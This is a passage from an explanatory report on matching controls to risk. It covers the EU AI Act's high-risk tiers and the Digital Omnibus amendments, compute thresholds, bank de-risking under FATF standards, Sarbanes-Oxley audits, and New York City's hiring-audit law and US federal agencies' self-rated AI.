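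Systems can also move up a tier. If Northgate started using its summarizer to evaluate employees, the new purpose could make the system high-risk, and Northgate would then take on the duties of its *provider*, the firm that develops a system or puts its name on it. The original vendor would normally have to help with technical information, unless it had clearly specified that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system.

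### One list of duties, applied with judgement

The Act's requirements are largely the same for all high-risk systems. A provider must manage risks, check its data, write technical documentation, build in automatic logging, supply instructions, make human oversight possible and reach suitable levels of accuracy and security. It must also have a quality management system and keep the documentation for ten years. These requirements apply both to an exam-marking tool used in a single school and to a model that scores a million loan applicants.

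A few duties vary by use. Two people must normally confirm a remote biometric identification match before anyone acts on it. Because Northgate uses credit scoring, it must assess how the scoring affects fundamental rights, which most private firms with high-risk systems don't have to do.

The duties leave room for judgement about how much to do. Article 14 requires oversight that is "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". Under Article 9, the provider works through the following steps and repeats them for as long as the system is in use:

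1. Identify the known and foreseeable risks.
2. Estimate them, both for the intended use and for misuse that people could reasonably foresee.
3. Add what monitoring reveals after launch.
4. Choose measures aimed at those risks, and check that the risk left over is acceptable.

The provider should first try to remove a risk through design, then add safeguards for what it cannot remove, and give users the information and training they need. It must test the system against measures and thresholds it set beforehand. For instance, Northgate might decide that refusal rates for applicants with similar finances must not differ by more than two percentage points between neighbourhoods. The Act does not specify a number, so two lenders could reasonably choose different limits.

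A provider cannot skip a requirement just because its system is only slightly dangerous. A system just inside the tier must meet every requirement, while one just outside may need little more than a database entry. An organization that sets its own tiers can avoid this jump by adding controls gradually.

### Proportion to risk and proportion to size

Much of what people call proportionality in the Act concerns the size of the firm. The amended provisions adjust different things for different reasons.

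| Provision | What can be lighter | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Article 6(3) | The high-risk list no longer applies | The system's role in a decision |
| Articles 9 and 14 | The choice and strength of safeguards | The system's risk |
| Article 11 | The form of the technical documentation | The provider's size |
| Article 17(2) | How the provider sets up its quality system | The provider's size |
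| Article 63 | Some elements of the quality system | The provider's size and its links to other firms |
| Article 99 | The maximum fine | The firm's size |

Small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) and *small mid-caps* may now use a simplified documentation form, which the independent bodies that assess some high-risk systems must accept. SMEs have fewer than 250 employees, and small mid-caps, which the Omnibus added, have fewer than 750. Both must also meet limits on turnover or assets.

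A start-up with twelve employees may sell a CV-sorting tool to 400 employers and affect far more people than a large company's tool for its own vacancies. The start-up still gets the shorter form. This is a defensible way to keep small firms in business, since paperwork costs them more per employee, but their systems aren't necessarily safer. Article 17(2) accordingly allows for a provider's size but still requires the degree of rigour needed for compliance.

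Confusing the two kinds of proportion can mislead both small and large firms. A small firm may think it qualifies for weaker safeguards when it qualifies only for simpler paperwork. A large firm may conclude that the Act gives it no flexibility, although the flexibility in Articles 6(3), 9 and 14 applies to firms of every size. Northgate may also have an advantage as a lender, because a financial institution that follows EU rules on internal governance has already met most of the requirement for a quality system.

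Article 4, on AI literacy, is the closest the Act comes to a uniform minimum requirement. It applies to everyone who provides AI systems or uses them professionally, whatever the system's risk tier. It originally required firms to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. Firms now only have to take measures to support AI literacy, and need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The European Union explained in the preamble that strict obligations didn't suit every type of firm and burdened smaller ones in particular.

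The measures must still take account of what employees already know, how they will use the system and whom it will affect. They cover all of Northgate's staff, but the training can differ. An underwriter who can overrule the scoring model needs to learn things that a user of the summarizer doesn't, even though one compulsory video for everyone would be easy to record.

### Sorting models by computing power

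General-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, have separate rules because nobody can list all their uses in advance. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research service briefing updated in October 2026, explains that the Act regulates AI systems by their risks and general-purpose models by their capabilities. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act calls models with *systemic risk*, have extra duties, including testing for large-scale dangers and reporting serious incidents.

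Capabilities are hard to measure, so the Act uses training compute as a stand-in. It presumes that a model belongs in the upper group if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. A common rule of thumb estimates the total as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the model) times the number of tokens (the fragments of text it learns from):

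- 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens need about 6 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold.
- 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens need about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, which is above it.

A developer can calculate whether a model will cross the threshold before training starts, and a regulator can check the calculation from a few records. But the threshold measures what went into the model rather than what it can do, and a model doesn't suddenly become dangerous when it crosses the threshold.

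Sara Hooker argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Better data and training methods can make a smaller model as capable as an older, larger one. Developers can also improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer before it responds, which adds nothing to its training compute. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), but only as a first filter for choosing which models regulators should examine more closely.

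The Act treats the threshold roughly as such a filter. A provider above it can argue that its model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can classify a model below it as posing systemic risk. The Commission must also update the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make it outdated. These corrections require judgement, which brings back some of the delay and argument that a simple number avoids. The provider must show that its model is an exception, so a developer in doubt may find it easier to accept the extra duties.

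### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The European Parliament approved the Omnibus in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. Parliament maintained in its press release, *AI Act* (2026), that the Act keeps its risk-based approach. The final text appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and took effect three days later.

| Matter | Before the Omnibus | After the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
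| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as credit scoring | Duties from 2 August 2026 | Duties from 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products such as medical devices | Duties from 2 August 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk AI in machinery | Direct duties under the AI Act | Duties through machinery law, due by 2 August 2028 |
| AI literacy | Ensure a sufficient level | Take measures to support it |
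| Simplified quality system | Firms with fewer than 10 employees | SMEs, unless they have partner or linked firms |

The Omnibus's new dates give firms another 16 months to qualify for an exemption similar to one in the original Act. A system already in service on the relevant date will face the high-risk duties only if its design later changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. If Northgate's scoring model is running in November 2027 and the bank leaves the design alone, the bank could avoid those duties indefinitely. An identical model that Northgate launched in January 2028 would face all of them. The exemption may also discourage firms from improving old systems.

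In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". She believes that the Act still overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the changes mostly give the EU more time. The text largely supports her on stand-alone systems, since Northgate will face much the same duties in December 2027 as it would have faced in August 2026.

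Trade unionists think the Omnibus weakens protection. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, written for the European Trade Union Confederation, Ståhl and Romani (2026) focus on machinery. They imagine a forklift whose AI fails to recognize a worker stepping out from behind some boxes, so the emergency brake never engages. The AI Act would have required testing and records that helped explain the failure. Machinery law has no equivalent AI duties yet, and nobody knows exactly how the Commission will write them.

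Their criticism is strongest on this uncertainty. It is weaker on timing, because the high-risk duties had not yet begun to apply to forklifts, and the replacement rules are due the day those duties start for other products. The Omnibus also requires protection consistent with the AI Act. The workers will be worse off if the Commission misses its deadline or omits something, but neither has happened so far.

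Raposo and the trade unionists mostly discuss different parts of the same law. ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, an overview by the policy scholar Philip Haynes for a research project, describes a broader shift towards removing what businesses regard as obstacles. But few of the Omnibus's changes match duties more closely to each system's risk. Most of the relief depends on a date, a sector or a firm's size.

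One exception is the definition of a *safety component*, which determines whether AI inside a regulated product can be high-risk. AI used solely for convenience, efficiency or quality control unrelated to safety no longer qualifies unless its failure would endanger someone's health or safety. Ståhl and Romani fear that narrowing the definition further could exclude systems such as AI-supported braking, but the present wording should include an emergency brake.

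### Canada's levels and the NIST framework

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019 and applies to federal departments, has more steps, so its requirements increase more gradually. Before launching a system that makes or supports decisions about people, a department completes a questionnaire, and the score places the system at one of four impact levels. A system at the two lower levels may decide without direct human involvement, but a person must make the final decision at the two upper levels. Other requirements, such as those for peer review and explanations, also increase with the level.

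Canadian departments can lower a system's score by taking enough precautions. A system with a raw score of 58 per cent would be at Level III, but the deduction for strong safeguards would move it to Level II. Under the EU Act, Northgate's scoring model stays high-risk no matter how well the bank tests it. Canada's method rewards good controls, but it also gives departments a reason to overstate their precautions.

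NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary and sets no risk tiers. Since 2023 it has given organizations a common way to map, measure and manage their risks, while leaving them to decide how much risk to tolerate. A firm can cite it to support almost any reasoned allocation of effort. But it gives a nervous reviewer little protection, because it doesn't define when a light check is enough.

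### Could a firm defend a lighter control?

The Act doesn't require independent validation or a twenty-page file for Northgate's summarizer or chatbot, though other laws on privacy, discrimination and consumer protection still apply to both. Northgate could rely on Article 6(3) for a tool with a minor role in lending if it completed the paperwork. For the scoring model, it could justify its choice of safeguards, but it couldn't justify omitting one that the Act requires.

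The Act therefore gives firms considerable support for proportionate controls, but it doesn't require them to loosen stricter ones. A firm may apply the high-risk requirements to every system it runs, so Northgate would not break the law by over-controlling the summarizer. The Act even provides for voluntary codes of conduct that extend those requirements to other systems.

Penalties also give providers a reason to rate a system as high-risk, though a weaker one than managers might fear. If an authority finds that a system rated lower was in fact high-risk, it must order the provider to correct this within a set period. The Act's procedure for such cases provides for fines if the provider fails to do so, or if it chose the lower rating to evade the rules.

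Suppose Northgate has a system that may be exempt, and full compliance would cost 60,000 (all figures here are invented). If Northgate treats the system as exempt and an authority disagrees, it will still have to spend the 60,000 and will lose another 100,000 while the system is suspended. Complying from the start is then cheaper on average only if the chance of such a ruling exceeds 37.5 per cent. If Northgate also expects a fine of 1 million, that threshold falls to about 5 per cent. A firm that wrongly expects honest errors to be punished like evasion will therefore put far more systems in the high tier.

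Unclear boundaries make this worse. Experts in the 2023 study of the draft Act could not settle about 40 cases, and a firm that treated them all as high-risk would have added that many systems to the tier. Practitioners also struggled when Schnitzer and colleagues tested them on the final text, which differs from the draft.

Practical examples helped those practitioners, and the Act required the Commission to publish a comprehensive list of them by 2 February 2026. According to the vendor Tech Jack Solutions, the classification guidelines were still a draft months after that deadline, when the Omnibus was awaiting publication. Firms were therefore planning for the high-risk duties without the examples most likely to improve how they rated risk.

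The European Union has accepted that vague wording can put too many systems in the high-risk tier. It said it changed the definition of a safety component because the old one could extend high-risk status further than the risks justified. This shows that lawmakers took the problem seriously, but they did not say how many firms had over-classified their systems. Doubt can also lead a firm to rate a system too low, which is a concern with New York City's rules on hiring software as well. Until the high-risk duties apply in December 2027, a firm risks little more than wasted preparation by classifying every system as high-risk, and no inspection has yet tested firms that classify none that way.

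## What happened when banks and company auditors were told to match controls to risk?

The EU's duties for high-risk AI have no track record yet, but two older attempts to match controls to risk do. Under international standards, banks are supposed to fit their money-laundering checks to the risk each customer poses. Many responded by refusing whole groups of customers. Since 2007, auditors of American companies have had to concentrate on the internal controls that matter most, and they cut back their work, at least for a time.

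### How banks should treat risky customers

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets the international standards against money laundering, and national governments write them into law. Under its *risk-based approach*, a bank adjusts its checks to how likely it judges a customer is to launder money. A business that handles cash and wires money abroad needs more checks than a pensioner with a small savings account. *Bank Secrecy Act* (2018), a study by the US Congress's audit agency, GAO, looked at banks near the Mexican border. One bank told GAO that it reviewed high-risk customers' transactions every three months and medium-risk customers' every six.

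Banks can also close the account. The FATF calls it *de-risking* when banks drop or restrict customers to avoid risk rather than manage it. Banks often do this to whole categories of customers, so a careful money transfer company loses its account along with a careless one. Northgate would be doing something similar if it banned all chatbots because some give bad advice about debt.

Surveys suggest that de-risking was widespread by 2015. The World Bank's *Withdrawal from Correspondent Banking* (2015) surveyed 110 banking authorities, 20 large international banks and 170 smaller banks about correspondent banking, in which one bank handles payments for another, often in a foreign currency. Seventy-five per cent of the large banks and about half the authorities reported a decline in these relationships. The World Bank's *Report on the G20 Survey on De-risking Activities in the Remittance Market*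 (2015) covered 82 money transfer operators, the companies that many migrants use to send money home. About 46 per cent had received notice that a bank would close their accounts. In a global survey by the IFC (2017), the World Bank's private-sector arm, 27 per cent of banks reported fewer correspondent relationships.

These figures may overstate the problem. The Center for Global Development pointed out that operators that had lost an account were probably more likely to answer a survey about lost accounts. It also noted that the correspondent banking survey shows how many banks cut relationships but not the net effect. Most of the smaller banks that looked for a replacement found one, though sometimes at a higher price.

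GAO's evidence is stronger because it surveyed a nationally representative sample of 406 banks. It estimated that 80 per cent of banks in the border region limited or refused accounts for high-risk customers because they drew closer attention from regulators. Yet banks had a specific reason for concern about many of the accounts they closed. Among border banks that closed accounts over money-laundering risk, about 93 per cent did so after reporting suspicious activity on those accounts. Even then, three of the 19 banks that GAO interviewed used a flat rule, generally closing an account automatically after a set number of reports, which ranged from one to four.

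### Fear, fines and profit

The World Bank asked why correspondent relationships were ending, and respondents could choose several reasons. The large banks had mostly ended the relationships, while the local and regional banks had lost them:

| Reason | Large international banks | Local and regional banks |
|---|---|---|
| Concern about money laundering or terrorist financing | 95% | 19% |
| International sanctions | 90% | 8% |
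| The bank's overall appetite for risk | 85% | 37% |
| Too little profit | 80% | 46% |
| Difficulty or cost of checking the other bank's customers | 65% | 15% |
| Enforcement actions | 40% | 8% |

Smaller banks put more weight on profit as a reason for de-risking, perhaps because large banks didn't always tell them the other reasons. The FATF (2014) also warned against treating de-risking purely as a money-laundering issue, since profitability, capital rules and anxiety after the financial crisis could all contribute. Dropping a customer who brings in too little money is an ordinary business decision.

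But profit and regulation are hard to separate. Suppose, with invented figures, that a money transfer company's account earns a bank 20,000 a year and full high-risk checks cost 25,000. The bank would lose 5,000 a year and close the account, which it would have kept without the checks. If lighter checks costing 12,000 were enough, the bank would make 8,000. It would still close the account if it feared a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a 50 million fine, because that adds an expected cost of 50,000. Even with the lighter checks, the account is worth keeping only if the bank puts the yearly chance of the fine below one in 6,250. Permission to use lighter checks therefore achieves little until the bank also believes it won't face a huge fine for an honest mistake.

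Several findings suggest that banks' fear went beyond the evidence about particular customers. One respondent told the World Bank that instead of a risk-based approach it had "a fear based approach". In the remittance survey, neither banks nor operators ranked actual violations by the operators among the top five reasons for closing accounts. Only two responding governments knew of a bank in their country that had faced enforcement action over its dealings with such operators. According to the FATF, the best-known enforcement cases of the period involved banks that had deliberately broken the law, some of them for over a decade. Honest banks therefore had less to fear than the headlines suggested, though they didn't know how much less.

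Fear also spread between banks. Some large banks told the World Bank that they left a country because others were leaving and they didn't want to be the last there. After US authorities named one bank in a small financial centre as a money-laundering concern, other banks there lost correspondent relationships too, although they had no dealings with it.

De-risking may even have made money laundering harder to detect. When operators lost access to banks, 74 per cent kept operating by other means, including personal bank accounts and physically transporting cash. This was a small group, probably about two dozen firms, and the World Bank did not measure whether overall risk rose. But the pattern resembles the growth of shadow AI at FinCo.

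### What the FATF did about it

In October 2014 the FATF said that cutting off entire classes of customer without seriously considering each customer's risk was not in line with its standards. The standards required banks to end a relationship only when they could not mitigate the risk, judged case by case. The FATF added that it did not expect "zero failure". In another statement, it asked supervisors to respond to each failure in proportion to its nature.

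A year after the first statement, the World Bank was still asking national supervisors to say unequivocally that they would not punish every failure to detect money laundering. It thought this would give banks the reassurance they said they lacked. The FATF could explain its own standard, but national supervisors examined the banks, and a bank that kept a risky customer had to satisfy them.

The FATF (2025) went further in February 2025 and changed the standard itself. It replaced "commensurate" with "proportionate". A proportionate measure corresponds to the risk and effectively mitigates it. Countries must now encourage simplified checks where risk is lower, not just allow them. Supervisors must also take into account what a bank has done to reduce its risks, so that they don't push it into excessive compliance.

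The last change matters most because it concerns supervisors, whom banks fear. It also needs the most explanation, and CGAP's *FATF's Revised Inclusion Guidance* argues that supervisors need clearer guidance on how to carry it out. It is too early to tell whether banks are keeping more customers as a result, because governments must first put the standard into their own rules. A fair test would compare similar customers before and after those rules change.

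American regulators have moved in the same direction. After GAO's 2018 report, they issued joint statements on matching examinations to a bank's risk, and in 2020 they revised the examination manual. GAO accepted this as carrying out its recommendation but did not report that de-risking had fallen. In February 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, introduced lighter money-laundering examinations for smaller banks. Its examiners can now rely more on a bank's own independent testing if the results are satisfactory, according to *OCC Continues to Reform Community Bank Supervision and Examination*.

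### Company audits after Enron

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404 requires managers to assess their company's internal controls over financial reporting every year. One such control is a rule that the person who approves a payment cannot also make it. At larger companies, the outside auditor must test the controls too. The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which writes the auditing standards and inspects the audit firms.

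The PCAOB's first standard for these audits, Auditing Standard No. 2, came out in 2004. Companies soon complained that auditors were working through checklists and testing controls whose failure could never cause a serious error. Financial Executives International, an association of finance managers, surveyed 217 companies and put the average first-year cost at $4.36 million. The PCAOB replied in May 2005 that auditors should use their judgement and fit their work to each client's risks instead of relying on standard checklists. A year later it announced that its inspectors would also look at whether auditors were working efficiently.

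In 2007 it replaced the standard with Auditing Standard No. 5:

| | 2004 standard | 2007 standard |
|---|---|---|
| What the auditor gives an opinion on | The controls and management's assessment of them | The controls only |
| Earlier audits | Each year's evidence had to stand on its own | Knowledge from earlier years could reduce testing where risk was low |
| Work by the company's own staff | The auditor's own work had to provide the main evidence | The auditor could rely more on competent, objective staff |
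| Small, simple companies | Little allowance | Audit scaled to size and complexity |

A 2009 Securities and Exchange Commission study found that the average annual cost of complying with section 404 had fallen by 19 per cent, from $2.87 million to $2.33 million. Some of that fall would probably have happened anyway, because companies had finished documenting their controls for the first time. In *The Regulation of Public Company Auditing*, Doogar, Sivadasan and Solomon (2010) found that audit fees were lower under the new standard than under the old one and followed clients' risk of fraud more closely. A proportionate rule should produce that closer match to risk, whereas a general fall in costs could just mean that auditors did less for everyone.

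The effect on audit quality is harder to judge. PCAOB inspectors found that auditors had too little evidence for their opinions on internal controls in 15 per cent of the audits inspected in 2010 and 22 per cent of those inspected in 2011. The PCAOB picks many audits because they look risky, so these figures are not estimates for all audits, and they don't prove that the new standard caused the failures. But they suggest that some auditors may have used their new freedom to do too little.

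The PCAOB published these findings and issued an alert to auditors in 2013. By 2015 the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, was complaining that inspections had pushed auditors back towards unnecessary work. The 2007 standard was still in force, so the wording of the rule cannot explain the new complaints. Auditors seem to have adjusted their work to what inspectors were looking for, which was wasted effort in 2006 and missing evidence a few years later.

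Auditors loosened their controls and many banks did not, probably mainly because the organization that told auditors to do less was also the one that would inspect them. Still, two cases are not enough to be sure, and there is another possible explanation. A bank that wants to save effort on a risky customer can drop the customer, whereas an auditor can do less work and keep the client.

### New guidance on bank models

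US bank regulators have also revised their guidance on the statistical models that banks use to set prices, measure risk and approve loans. The 2011 version already let banks vary their checks, but some small banks believed they had to validate every model each year. In 2025 the OCC clarified that this was not required and that examiners would not criticize a bank solely for how often it validated its models if its approach suited its risks, as *OCC Updates Exam Policies to Reduce Burdens for Community Banks* reports.

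In April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and a third regulator replaced the 2011 guidance with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*. A bank now judges how *material* a model is from its purpose and how much business depends on it. Material models need more rigorous oversight, but for an immaterial one it may be enough to list it, monitor its performance and watch for changes that would make it material. The regulators wrote that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism", though they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law.

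That is a much stronger assurance than the FATF could give, but it doesn't cover the AI systems where it is most needed. The regulators left out generative AI and AI agents, which can take actions on their own, because the technology is new and changing quickly. If Northgate were a large American bank, the guidance would apply to its scoring model, which is built from decision trees, but not to its summarizer, and probably not to its chatbot. Northgate would have official support for tailoring its checks on the scoring model, the most dangerous of the three systems, but not for checking the safest one lightly. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) promised a request for information about banks' use of AI.

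Examiners were already asking banks about AI in routine examinations by June, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026) reported that in September an umbrella group for state regulators, who supervise about 79 per cent of American banks, published questions and risk tiers that examiners may use. On 4 November the OCC published *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its own examiners. The title is the OCC's new name for AI, which it adopted after a presidential order.

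In its framework, the OCC (2026) suggests that controls could become stricter as the consequences of failure grow. It notes that a simple agent with permission to start payments could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafts. Northgate's summarizer would count as lower risk under that test. But Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) says the framework sets no expectations for banks, so a bank cannot treat it as a guarantee that a light check will be enough.

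Banks also have to consider whether the relaxed approach will last. In October the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee urged regulators to scrap recent limits on when examiners can criticize banks, warning that the limits could obstruct oversight of growing AI risks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. A bank that dismantles its reviews now may face a stricter examiner in three years, as auditors did after 2010, when it will be too late to document old decisions.

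### Applying these cases to AI

Unlike banks, most organizations that use AI have no examiner who visits regularly. A retailer that runs light checks on its chatbot may never hear from any authority that they were enough. The closest it can get is approval from a certification auditor or a large customer, neither of which can protect it from a lawsuit or a regulator. Such firms are closer to the banks of 2014, which had a standard that favoured matching controls to risk but little assurance from anyone who could punish them.

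AI also resembles money laundering in that failures rarely come to light. A bank may never learn that a customer laundered money, just as Northgate may never learn that its model refused credit to the wrong people. Supervisors in both fields therefore have trouble showing that lighter checks did no harm, so they may be slow to approve them.

Organizations are probably less tempted to refuse AI tools, however, than banks are to refuse money transfer companies. A money transfer company brings a bank little profit, and few people at the bank will argue for it. An AI tool usually has a team that wants to use it and a manager who will defend it. Perhaps that is why so few of the German companies in ZEW's survey banned generative AI, while three-quarters of border banks limited or refused accounts for businesses such as money transfer companies.

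## What happens when organizations rate their own risk?

Most organizations have no examiner to question how they rate the risk of their own AI, and a high rating costs them money. This is probably the strongest argument against risk tiers. The best evidence comes from a New York City law on hiring software and from how US federal agencies rate their own AI.

### New York's hiring law

New York City adopted Local Law 144 in December 2021 and began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. The law covers software that scores, classifies or recommends job candidates. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

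The main figure in each audit is the *impact ratio*. In an example from *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), a tool assesses 100 men and 100 women and advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8. Under a rule of thumb called the *four-fifths rule*, US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination.

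The law doesn't cover every hiring tool. It applies only when an employer uses the output to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making", which in effect creates two tiers. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law and defined that phrase in its final rule, the *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023). The law covers a tool if the employer does any of the following:

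- relies on the tool's output alone
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion
- uses the output to overrule other conclusions, including a person's

Suppose Northgate hires in New York, interviews every applicant, and ranks them by a weighted total of a tool's score (34 per cent), the interview (33 per cent) and experience (33 per cent). The law covers the tool at these weights. If Northgate moves one percentage point from the score to the interview, the law no longer covers the tool, although the ranking will hardly change. Two employers can therefore use the same software on the same kind of applicant while only one needs an audit.

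In April 2023, the month the city issued the rule, Gibson Dunn (2023) told clients that employers could apparently skip the audit if their use fell outside the listed circumstances. An employer that reaches this conclusion doesn't have to tell anyone, whereas a firm that relies on the EU's exemption for systems that play only a minor role must at least write down its reasons and register the system.

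### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, tested the law a few months after enforcement began. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker might, spending up to half an hour on each. They found 18 audits and 13 notices to candidates. Of these, 14 audits and 12 notices were from the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York City.

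These numbers are very low, but they don't prove that employers broke the law. An employer with no audit on its website might not use a covered tool, might never have heard of the law, might have decided that it didn't apply, or might still be looking for an auditor. It might also have commissioned an audit and withheld it, or posted it where no student could find it. Wright and colleagues use the term *null compliance* for this situation, in which an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer is breaking the law or exempt from it.

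The researchers also wrote to the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One employer said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City, so the law changed at least one employer's behavior. Another had posted an audit with a long disclaimer in which it argued that the law did not cover its tool.

Some employers seem to have withheld audits deliberately. In a companion study, several auditors said clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. Auditors also said many, perhaps most, tools on the market failed the four-fifths rule. Yet only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the audits that Wright and colleagues collected were below the rule's threshold of 0.8. Selective publication would explain this difference, though the data cannot prove it.

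The sample came largely from employers that hire Cornell University students, so it provides little evidence about warehouses or restaurants. The students also didn't submit applications, so they would have missed any notice that an employer sent only to applicants.

### Why an employer might stay silent

Local Law 144 sets no limit on bias. An employer whose tool has an impact ratio of 0.5 satisfies the law by publishing that figure. But other laws still forbid discrimination, and a rejected candidate could use the figure in a lawsuit, so complying with the city's law can increase an employer's legal risk.

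Suppose an audit would cost Northgate $20,000, and publishing a bad result would add $100,000 in expected legal costs (both figures are invented). At the top rate, the fine for one violation that lasts a year is $547,500. An unscrupulous Northgate would expect to save money by skipping the audit if it put the chance of that fine below about 22 per cent. The law doesn't specify whether a violation means one tool, one applicant or one job advertisement, so the fine, if imposed, could be much larger.

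Fear of blame pushed Northgate's reviewer towards high ratings. That fear is probably weaker here, because a rejected job candidate rarely knows what part a tool played in the decision.

### What the published audits leave out

Gerchick and colleagues searched for audits for more than a year and by early November 2024 had collected 116, in 44 reports. They found audits for only about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. According to an industry report, more than 98 per cent of those companies used software to track applicants. Not all of them should necessarily have published an audit, because some tracking software only files applications and some employers give the software's scores little weight.

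Employers did publish some unflattering results, so any selective publication was far from complete. In 53 per cent of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with the nine low ratios that Wright and colleagues found, because an audit can report ratios for many groups and counts towards the 53 per cent if just one of them is low.

The published ratios are also less certain than they look, because 83 per cent of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. In the example with 100 men and 100 women, suppose another 20 applicants did not state their sex. If all 20 were women and the tool rejected them, it advanced 40 of 120 women, and the true ratio is 0.67. If it advanced all 20, the true ratio is 1. An audit that leaves those 20 people out would report 0.8 in both cases.

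Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the audits that disclosed how many applicants had missing data. In the worst case, 70 per cent of the ratios could be below 0.8. That case is unrealistic, as they acknowledge, because it assigns every missing applicant to whichever group is being tested. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the others, the share fell to 28 per cent. The real share could be lower, because both figures assume that the tool rejected all the missing applicants in the group.

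Some audits contained little information about the employer's own hiring. The law lets employers pool data with other users of the same tool, so an employer can post an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. It also allows test data when real data are too scarce, and at least one auditor used randomly generated scores. These employers had accepted that the law covered them, so the control failed in these cases, not the employers' rating of their own risk.

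Two of the six researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which has campaigned for stricter rules on hiring software. But the team published its data and code, so others can check the counts.

### The city checked employers that had come forward

The department responsible for the law had little capacity to question employers' decisions. In June 2025 its commissioner, Vilda Vera Mayuga, told the city council that the department was "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence" and that the previous administration had provided no new resources for the job. Mayuga added that the department had received few complaints and took an "education-first approach" (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025).

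In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's first two years of enforcement. The department had checked 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The auditors also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 helpline, and 75 per cent of the calls never reached the department. One test caller was told to complain to the employer. The small number of complaints is therefore weak evidence that employers were obeying the law.

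The 17 potential problems don't show whether employers were right to call themselves exempt. Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 32 companies came from lists of employers that had already published audits. The problems concerned matters such as audit quality and the auditor's independence. An employer that had published nothing was not in the sample, so it faced less risk from this review than one that had tried to comply.

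The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It fully accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. But it declined to research why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations nobody had reported, the changes most likely to reach silent employers. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI, a consultancy that sells bias audits and would gain from stricter enforcement, but their account matches DLA Piper's on the main findings.

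Enforcement may now become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a new commissioner, more money and staff, and a new research and analytics division, and that algorithmic decision-making is one of its priorities. A useful first step would be to ask a random sample of silent employers what software they use. Cunningham and Witt's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) similarly warns employers that structured reviews can often find breaches that individual complaints miss.

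### Federal agencies and high-impact AI

US federal agencies also rate their own AI, but they have to publish more of the results. The Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memo known as M-25-21, defines *high-impact AI* as AI that "could have significant impacts when deployed" and requires agencies to follow minimum practices for it. For other uses, agencies should match their risk management to the risk they expect. The memo doesn't apply to AI that is part of a national security system.

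The minimum practices include testing before launch, an impact assessment, monitoring for harm, staff training, a fail-safe, a way to appeal and a way for users to give feedback. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to adopt them or stop using the AI. Agencies can waive a practice for a particular system, for example if following it would "create an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operation", but they must report the waiver publicly.

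After the deadline, a news site asked 28 agencies what they had done and compared their answers with their public inventories. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes a mixture of compliance, delay and changed ratings:

| Agency | High-impact uses | Position after the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 90 deployed | Filled in all the compliance fields; withdrew four uses from service |
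| Labor | 1 | Reported full compliance |
| NASA | 1 | Reported safeguards in place, but its inventory showed unfinished monitoring plans and no completed independent review |
| State | 2, after retiring a third | Met some requirements; gave no information on appeals |
| Environmental Protection Agency | 1 deployed | Had not met every requirement; lowered the rating of a records system |
| Energy | Lowered the rating of both deployed uses | Did not respond to questions |
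| National Science Foundation, Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Small Business Administration | None identified | No high-impact duties |
| General Services Administration | Unknown | Published an inventory without risk levels |
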